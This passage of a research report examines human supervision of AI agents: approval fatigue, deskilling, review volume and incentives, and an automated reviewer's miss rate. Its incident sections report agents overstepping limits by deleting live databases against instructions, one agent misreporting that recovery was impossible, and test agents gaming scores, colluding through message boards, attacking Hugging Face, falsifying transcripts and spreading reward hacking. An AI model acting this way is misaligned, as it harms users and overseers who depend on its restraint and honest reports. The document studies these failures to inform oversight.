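Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for critical roles than for office work in general. Programming is unusual because programmers can undo most mistakes and install new tools themselves.

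### Ability and permission

An AI takes over a role only if someone allows it to work alone. A manager may give permission, but a regulator, an insurer or a large customer can also refuse it. Permission can be withdrawn without any change in the AI's capabilities, as when California banned Waymo's cars from freeways.

Permission can also come too early. The Claude Code users who switched off permission checks did not have to show first that the agent was reliable enough. In low-stakes work, firms may hand over roles as soon as doing so saves money. Handing over critical roles usually requires approval from more people, but changes to a firm's internal systems often require none from outside the firm. A bank might need a regulator's approval to let AI make lending decisions but not to let it update the software that records the loans.

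Even the most ambitious company plans retain some supervision. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, describes progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The automated researcher would work under human supervision, and people still set the research priorities and decide which systems to release.

### Robots

Forecasters expect firms to hand over physical work more slowly. The market research firm Interact Analysis expects sales of humanoid robots to accelerate around 2032 and exceed 700,000 in 2035. Nearly 25,000 were shipped in the first half of 2026. If shipments reach 50,000 for the year, they would need to grow by about 34% a year to reach 700,000 in 2035. That is far below the past year's fivefold growth, so the forecast could be too low, at least for shipments.

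At the speed of ZhaoFeng's humanoids, 700,000 robots would do the work of about 260,000 people per shift. They could work two or three shifts a day and will probably get faster. But firms installed nearly as many conventional robots in 2025 and still employed people in their factories.

Reliability is likely to decide when robots can work alone. The better humanoids have a failure rate of 2%, and Samsung's head of robotics wants 0.01%, which is 200 times lower. If the failure rate halves every year, robots will take between seven and eight years to reach that target, getting there in early 2034. At the pace of Xiaomi's improvement between March and July, they would take a little over a year. But Xiaomi's improvement was on a single job, and the last failures tend to have rare causes that take longer to find. Samsung is therefore more likely to meet its 2030 target for planning and inspection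 than for assembly.

### Three possible futures

Each scenario below describes what firms would probably hand over to AI if its abilities and firms' willingness to use them develop at a certain speed. Work is "handed over" when AI does it with minimal or no supervision.

| Speed | Roles handed over by 2031 | Roles handed over by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Routine coding, common customer questions, warehouse picking | Bookkeeping, small payments, night shifts on standard production lines |
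| Middle | Most software changes, small payments, routine purchasing, some factory scheduling | Most back-office work, operation of company computer systems, production lines that switch between products |
| Fast | Whole software projects, most finance work including large payments, much AI research | Management of many online companies, most office jobs, much factory work, some control of power grids and other critical systems |

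In the slow picture, agents keep improving on benchmarks but much less on real work. If the 16-minute horizon that Naam calculated for OpenAI doubles every year, agents would succeed 80% of the time on a day's work in autumn 2031 and on a month's work in early 2036. Firms would still review most projects, and regulators would approve critical uses one at a time. Evidence for this picture would include humanoids stuck at a 98% or 99% success rate, more restrictions like California's, and firms returning to manual approval after expensive mistakes.

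In the middle scenario, agents can do most office work by about 2030, but firms take several more years to reorganise. They first hand over the roles where work is easiest to check and mistakes are easiest to reverse. Large payments, medical decisions and control of dangerous machinery still need a person's approval in 2036. One sign of this scenario would be a steady rise in the share of Google DeepMind's code changes with very little human involvement, from 11.9% in September 2026 to more than half by 2030. Another would be insurers offering ordinary cover for unsupervised agents in finance. This scenario fits current evidence best, since agents are improving quickly but do much worse on real work than on benchmarks.

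The fast scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some support for this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead, though human researchers were still in control. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

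The fast scenario would look more likely if OpenAI had an automated researcher that needed little supervision by 2028, models matched people on METR's judgement tasks, and robots reached 99.99% in many different jobs. Firms would also have to start trusting agents with large, irreversible decisions, and they might not do so even if the models improved.

The AI companies' figures for real work could show fairly soon which picture is most accurate for software. If OpenAI's 80% horizon doubles every 130 days from 16 minutes in October 2026, it will reach nearly two hours by October 2027, compared with 32 minutes if it doubles once a year.

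## Why does human supervision weaken?

Human supervision of AI agents weakens because people stop paying attention, lose the skills to spot mistakes, have too much to check, and benefit from checking less. Attention can fade within one working session, while skills probably take months or years to decline. The evidence is strongest for fading attention. For the other causes, it consists mostly of surveys, small medical studies and rough calculations.

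### Attention

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. Anthropic tested it in 2026 in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

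Of 1,053 testers shown a dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%) and did equally well in long and short sessions.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures.

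| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone stopped 937 commands and missed 116 dangerous ones. The testers caught only six of those 116, about 5%, so using both checks would have stopped 943. A firm may therefore gain very little by having a tired person check the commands that an automated reviewer has approved.

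Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command. Others may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The testers also had less to lose than programmers at work, because they weren't working on their own projects. Programmers protecting their own files might do better, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the share they would catch.

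Anthropic sells auto mode, so it benefits from a result like this. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by uselessly blocking everything. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people can't safely approve an agent's actions every few steps, but notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

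Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model reviewed sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, grading how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

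This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, and people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm in ordinary use. A model did the grading, and its mistakes could affect the result.

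The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't by itself prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. The experiment is more informative because Anthropic knew which command the testers should have refused.

Many programmers say they don't read permission requests closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend not to notice their own inattention.

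Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code is not enough, because an agent can delete a database or read a password without leaving a trace in the code it delivers.

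Some approval requests don't contain enough information for even an alert person to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking.) Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases approval was automatic, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

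People did better in an experiment with fewer and clearer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these.

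That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were very different. Yan described each action in plain English, and participants spent less than two and a half minutes in total on their decisions. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants often had a reason to refuse, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. Even in these favourable conditions, participants let through about 40% of the unwanted actions.

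### Skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". A machine takes over the routine work, and a person watches it and steps in when it fails. But someone who no longer does the work gets out of practice and knows less about what is happening at any given moment. As the machine becomes more capable, the person becomes less prepared for the rare emergency it can't handle.

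An accounts clerk who processes 100 invoices a day gets to know the suppliers. She might notice that a haulage company has billed for a Sunday, when it never delivers. If she supervised an agent doing the job instead, she would see only the invoices it flagged as unclear. After a year, she wouldn't know the newer suppliers and would be less practised at spotting odd invoices, which her replacement might never learn to do.

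Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this problem worse, summarising their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and work through problems themselves. This makes them worse at judging the agent's work and more likely to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a confident, fluent answer is correct. Experienced people can also misjudge an agent's work when they use it slightly outside their own field, as when a programmer has it write code in an unfamiliar language.

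Poor oversight could also make later agents harder to oversee. Developers train models partly on how people respond to them. If tired users approve whatever looks plausible, and a developer counts each approval as a success, training may reward agents for plans that are easy to skim rather than correct. An agent might also learn which faults people rarely look for. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility but don't show that it has happened.

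The best direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors get worse at working without AI after they start using it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced software that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. When working without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

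If the patients in the two periods were otherwise alike, a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% means that doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them. The study wasn't randomised, so the mix of patients could have changed between the periods.

A later trial in Norway found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists performed before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

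| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they were using AI. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after using AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

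Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because of when they measured performance. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may disappear once people go back to working unaided. That would help a hospital that removes its AI, but not a firm that keeps its agents running, because the firm's overseers, like the Polish doctors, have to spot mistakes while relying on AI every day.

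In both studies, the AI did only part of the job. The endoscopists still moved the instrument and examined the bowel themselves, so they kept practising most of their skills. A clerk who stops processing invoices altogether would get much less practice and might lose more skill, though nobody seems to have measured this for AI agents.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. Agents may also change too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. A programmer who has learned where one model tends to fail may have to start again with the next one a few months later.

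Another objection is that agents could explain themselves better. Mitchell and colleagues agree that this would help, but people need good judgement to evaluate an explanation, and they may be losing that judgement. A wrong explanation can also make people more confident in the agent.

### Volume

A firm can start another agent in seconds, but a person can read only a limited amount in a day. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the ten supervision tasks in the survey very or extremely demanding.

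No one has a good count of how much work AI agents do worldwide, but the computing capacity available to run them is a rough proxy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. If a firm's agents take 4.6 times as many actions every year and its reviewers can only check the same number, the share they check falls by more than three quarters each year.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
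|---|---|---|---|
| Agent actions a month | 10,000 | 46,000 | 211,600 |
| Actions that people check | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share checked | 20% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Actions that nobody checks | 8,000 | 44,000 | 209,600 |

The reviewers could keep checking 20% of actions by working faster. If they now spend a minute on each action, they would have 13 seconds after one year and less than three seconds after two. The review rate would still be 20%, but hardly anyone could judge a complicated payment in three seconds.

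These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast. Firms may use some of the extra capacity for longer reasoning about the same tasks. If actions grew only 2.6-fold a year, in line with ordinary computing capacity, the share checked would fall to 7.7% after one year and 3% after two. A firm that uses agents only to pay its existing suppliers might see no growth in actions, because it would still receive the same number of invoices.

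At some firms the growth may be faster. Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. If actions grow at that rate and the amount of human review stays the same, the share of actions reviewed falls from 20% to below 1% in five months.

A falling share of checked actions matters less if the aim is only to estimate how often the agent goes wrong. If reviewers check 2,000 actions at random and find errors in 1% of them, the true error rate is probably between about 0.6% and 1.4%, whether the agent took 10,000 actions or 200,000. But reviewers don't catch errors in the actions they leave unchecked. At a 1% error rate, there would be 80 such errors a month now, 440 after one year and about 2,100 after two. A firm can tolerate that if the errors are spelling mistakes in emails, but not if they are large payments to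 the wrong account.

### Incentives

One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that permission requests defeat the point of being faster, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, since keen programmers may be more likely to choose it, but the figure gives managers a reason to drop manual approval.

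Skipping review can look like a good decision for years even when it isn't. Suppose a firm's agent prepares 10,000 payments a month, and a clerk who costs $30 an hour spends a minute checking each one. The checks cost $60,000 a year. Suppose also that without them, the firm has a 10% chance each year of losing $1 million to a fraud that the clerk would have caught. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the checks are worth paying for.

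But a firm that skips the checks has a 90% chance of getting through the first year without a loss, and a 59% chance of getting through five. Most such firms would have saved $300,000 by then and would seem better run than their more careful rivals. Those rivals may feel they have to cut their own checks to compete on price. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years has even less reason to keep them.

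A good record also makes people trust an agent more, which is reasonable if someone has checked the record. An agent known to have paid 5,000 invoices correctly probably deserves less attention than it did on its first day. But if nobody checked most of those payments, the agent may have made errors that went unnoticed. Past success is also poor evidence of how an agent will handle new work, such as paying foreign suppliers for the first time.

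Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many requests they approve. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

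How a firm describes its AI may also affect supervision. In a preliminary paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check work less carefully when they think of the AI as a colleague. They gave human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. Managers in each field received the same documents, but some read that an AI tool had produced them, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

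Describing the AI as an employee rather than a tool made no significant difference across all 813 managers. Among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, however, those who thought an AI employee had written the documents were 16% less accurate at finding errors than those who thought an AI tool had. They also assigned themselves about nine percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents, and the AI about eight points more.

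Some publicity has made this result sound more general than it is. In *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, the consulting firm BCG summarises Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) as finding that managers identified 18% fewer errors, but does not mention that the effect appeared only in one group. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, however, explains that the overall differences were insignificant. About 23% of the managers in the original survey worked at firms with AI on the organisation chart. If the share was similar in the experiment, the 16% figure comes from comparing two groups of only about 60 people each.

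These managers were also much more likely to ask for another review when they thought the AI was an employee, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. A second reviewer might catch what they had missed. But if that reviewer assumes the manager has already read the document properly, the firm pays for a second review that may also miss the errors.

### Can less human review be safer?

If people have limited attention, asking them to approve more actions can make them worse at catching the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The person reviewing 500 may be too tired to notice the one request that matters, even though that system appears safer. The paper supports this with mathematical models rather than tests on people, though the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits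 the argument.

A medical trial shows that reducing human review can work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial of about 106,000 women, half had their scans read that way. For the other half, AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the highest-risk scans. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and that false alarms were no more common with AI. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. According to ecancer, interim results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

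The trial is good evidence for reducing the number of human checks but not for removing them, because a radiologist still looked at every scan. It also doesn't separate the benefit of choosing which scans needed a second reader from the benefit of the marks on the scans. And mammograms are unusually convenient to check, because each scan is a separate case, the radiologists are specialists, and a later diagnosis can reveal what they missed.

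For AI agents, the safest amount of human review also depends on how much more work firms give the agents once they remove approvals. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%, about an eighth as many. If auto mode encouraged people to use agents so much that the number of dangerous commands rose more than eightfold, more would get through than under human review, and the firm would suffer more harm in total even though each action was safer. At growth of 4.6-fold a year, an eightfold rise would take about 16 months.

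Reducing the number of requests doesn't guarantee that people will consider the remaining ones carefully, either. Yan had another group of participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each type of action, they chose whether the assistant could always do it, could never do it, or had to ask first. They saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the group that decided on every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan recruited extra participants only for the group that set rules.

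### Where human attention still works

People seem to pay more attention to an agent's plan than to its individual actions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read the plans and think about them, but not necessarily that they find dangers. A user may prefer another design, and a long plan gives them more to disagree with.

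A person also has an advantage in judging a plan because they know what they want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked it to, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. An automated reviewer can learn that deleting a database is dangerous, but it may not know that the customer wanted a repair rather than a new product.

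Approving a plan isn't enough if the agent then departs from it. Developers seem to recognise this, since 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when its instructions were ambiguous. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they were more careful with requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% with unexpected requests.

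Having something concrete to check also helps. Wu and colleagues found that developers who looked at a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to live systems or access to sensitive data without reviewing them closely. These developers may simply have been more careful, but a comparison does let them see what has changed without having to work it out from a command.

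Human approval is most useful for a small number of important decisions that a person can understand and still has time to stop. A clerk who sees three large payments a day, each with a note that the supplier's bank details have changed, has time to phone each supplier, but she couldn't do that for 400 payments an hour.

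## What has gone wrong when agents worked unwatched?

The best-documented failures of unsupervised agents include deleted databases and a break-in by agents that were trying to cheat on a test. Thieves have also used a company's own AI tool to steal from it. In most of these cases the AI had access that its job didn't require, and nothing checked its actions before they caused damage. The public record can't show how often agents cause harm, because companies choose what to disclose and rarely count the jobs that went well.

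### Deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. The agent had access to a live database, but Lemkin had told it to change nothing without his permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands. It also told him that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself, so the lasting damage was small. Lemkin's freeze on changes was only an instruction that the software didn't enforce. Replit has since begun separating test databases from live ones automatically, which would have stopped the deletion whatever commands the agent ran.

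PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had a similar failure on 24 April 2026. During a routine task, its coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume. This erased the live database in nine seconds, and the backups appeared to be gone too. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system.

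The data loss soon left some rental firms without records for customers arriving to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the hosting company, Railway, had recovered the data by 27 April.

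Two checks were missing, a limit on what the agent could access and a delay before deletions took effect. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation. The agent found an access token (a password for software) on the user's computer. The token opened everything in the company's account, although Railway also offers tokens that work for only one project. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent's command took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to such commands as well. The delay is probably the more useful check, since it works even if nobody foresaw what an agent might delete.

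In another case, the Financial Times reported that part of Amazon's cloud service went down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let the company's Kiro agent make changes. According to The Decoder, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon instead blames user error, saying someone had set the access controls wrongly. It also says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers asked about it. Both explanations could be true, since the wrong permissions would have let the agent act on a bad choice. Amazon now requires a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

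Some victims have not recovered all their data. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

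Developers publish little about how to undo an agent's mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 research papers and other public documents about agents. They found that 40 clearly described how agents use tools, but only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action. Some companies may have recovery systems that they don't describe in public.

### A hijacked AI tool

In October 2026 thieves stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking unit, which North Korea denies. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer downloaded a program the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold and send cryptocurrency. In September they interviewed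 another engineer for a fake job and gave him a coding assignment that infected his work computer.

On 20 October the hackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' computers. One of those engineers had permission to deploy software. Nine days later the hackers used that permission to reach the service that authorises transfers and began emptying the wallets.

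IBTimes UK's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interview and Malicious Ad* (2026) reports that Binance noticed the theft only when it saw unusually large transfers. The hackers took 233 million units of one currency, XRP, in four minutes. The last transfer came nearly four hours after the first, and on average more than $26 million left every minute. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. According to The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months*, the company will cover its customers' losses.

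Press reports don't explain what the AI tool was for or why it could reach other people's computers, so it is hard to judge how much freedom it had. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* quotes Binance's description, "compromised internal AI tooling". If the tool had needed each engineer's consent before acting on that engineer's computer, the hackers would have had to find another way in. Even after they got in, a withdrawal limit of, for example, $100 million an hour would have kept the loss to about $400 million, though it might also have delayed customers' withdrawals.

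Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element in the attack, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. The fake recruiter, the infected files and the overly broad permissions needed no AI. The theft is therefore weak evidence that agents make bad decisions, but it shows that an internal tool with access to many computers is valuable to a thief. Segal adds that an employee may be slow to report an infected computer if that means admitting they were job hunting at work.

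### Agents with the wrong aim

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI meant the agents to solve the tasks, but many tried to get a passing score by any means. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, so agents could not pass them honestly. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

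The agents compromised parts of both companies' systems. Neither METR nor OpenAI has estimated the cost of the damage, but METR's investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of AI computing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. At one point, OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

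OpenAI might have prevented the attack by checking that every task was possible, or caught it sooner by stopping the tests until someone had explained the traffic seen in May. A firm could make the same mistake with ordinary work, for example by telling an accounts agent to clear every invoice by Friday when some have no delivery record. The agent can then meet the target only by approving payments it shouldn't. The agent needs a way to report that it can't finish, without the firm counting that as a failure.

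METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A firm that relies on reviewing logs afterwards therefore needs to keep them where its agents can't alter them.

### How cheating spreads

The OpenAI agents shared ideas for cheating, but a later investigation can't easily show whether one agent's cheating caused another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, and one of the tests used to check it was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

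Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated.

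Cheating spread among the agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. If a firm blocks a bad action but leaves it in a log that other agents read, those agents may learn how to do it.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, but no label showed whether the check had accepted it. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

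Warnings helped if they came early enough. When honest agents warned the others that the test was faulty, cheating in the networks reached only 12%. But in teams where the automatic check had already accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The agents' work lacked a second test, hidden from them, that code would have to pass before the record listed it as accepted.

The 94% figure is not an estimate of how agents behave in firms, because every task had a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, whereas most real jobs can be done honestly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

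### Why copies fail together

About 80% of Vaid's agents were copies of one OpenAI model. Copies can act differently because language models choose their words partly at random. Only a few of these copies cheated when they worked alone. But they have all learned the same things, so what misleads one is likely to mislead the others. In the networks, many copies cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 followed the rule on the second.

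Employees vary more than copies of an AI model do. One clerk may know a supplier personally, and another may have fallen for a fake invoice before. Suppose a fraudster sends a fake invoice to 100 clerks, each of whom has a 1% chance of paying it, independently of the others. Suppose also that a certain AI model would pay 1% of fake invoices, and that every copy of it would pay the same ones.

| | 100 independent clerks | 100 identical copies |
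|---|---|---|
| Average number of payments to the fraudster | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no payments | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more payments | Less than one in a million | 1% |

The average loss is the same, but the copies usually make no mistakes and occasionally make 100 at once. Their record may look perfect for a long time, and a firm that could easily survive one bad payment might not survive 100 on the same day. A fraudster who finds a fake invoice that gets paid can also keep sending it.

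Real clerks and copies fall somewhere between these extremes. Employees can also fail together, for example by following the same bad procedure. Copies of an agent usually share their instructions and tools as well as their model, and one update can change them all at once. A reviewer built on the same model may also miss the same errors, as happened when an AI manager supervised Anthropic's shopkeeping agent. Waymo's cars, which all run the same software, kept entering closed roadworks.

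### Slow failures

There seems to be no well-documented case of an unsupervised agent whose small errors built up unnoticed in a firm for months. The closest examples involve simpler AI systems. SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* describes a tool that Starbucks introduced to prevent shortages in its shops. The tool confused oat milk with whole milk and failed to recognise some products. Starbucks withdrew it from every shop after nine months, following complaints from staff. SAN doesn't report what the errors cost. A weekly hand count of a few shelves would have shown how often the tool was wrong.

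The news site CNET had a worse failure, because it published errors before finding them. It used AI to write dozens of articles. After journalists at Futurism asked about them, CNET's editors reviewed every one and found mistakes in more than half. If they had reviewed the first ten, they would almost certainly have discovered the problem.

The lack of cases involving agents doesn't show that slow failures are rare. A deleted database stops a business within minutes, but nobody may ever notice a slightly wrong payment. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong. A clerk who checks 100 random payments a month has about a 10% chance of seeing an error in any given month. On average, she would take more than ten months to find the first, and by then the agent would have made over 100 wrong payments. If the errors all involve one small supplier, checking a few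 payments to each supplier would find them sooner.

### What incident reports can show

Incident reports are good evidence of what can go wrong and which checks were missing, but poor evidence of how often it happens. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Nobody knows how many jobs went well, so this count can't establish whether such failures are common or rare.

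Companies also have reasons to keep failures quiet. The public knows about the Replit and PocketOS cases because customers posted about them, and about Amazon's because employees talked to a newspaper. If an agent deletes a firm's data and the firm restores it overnight, the firm may never tell anyone. Some firms may not know they have had an incident. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests only after OpenAI disclosed its problem. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

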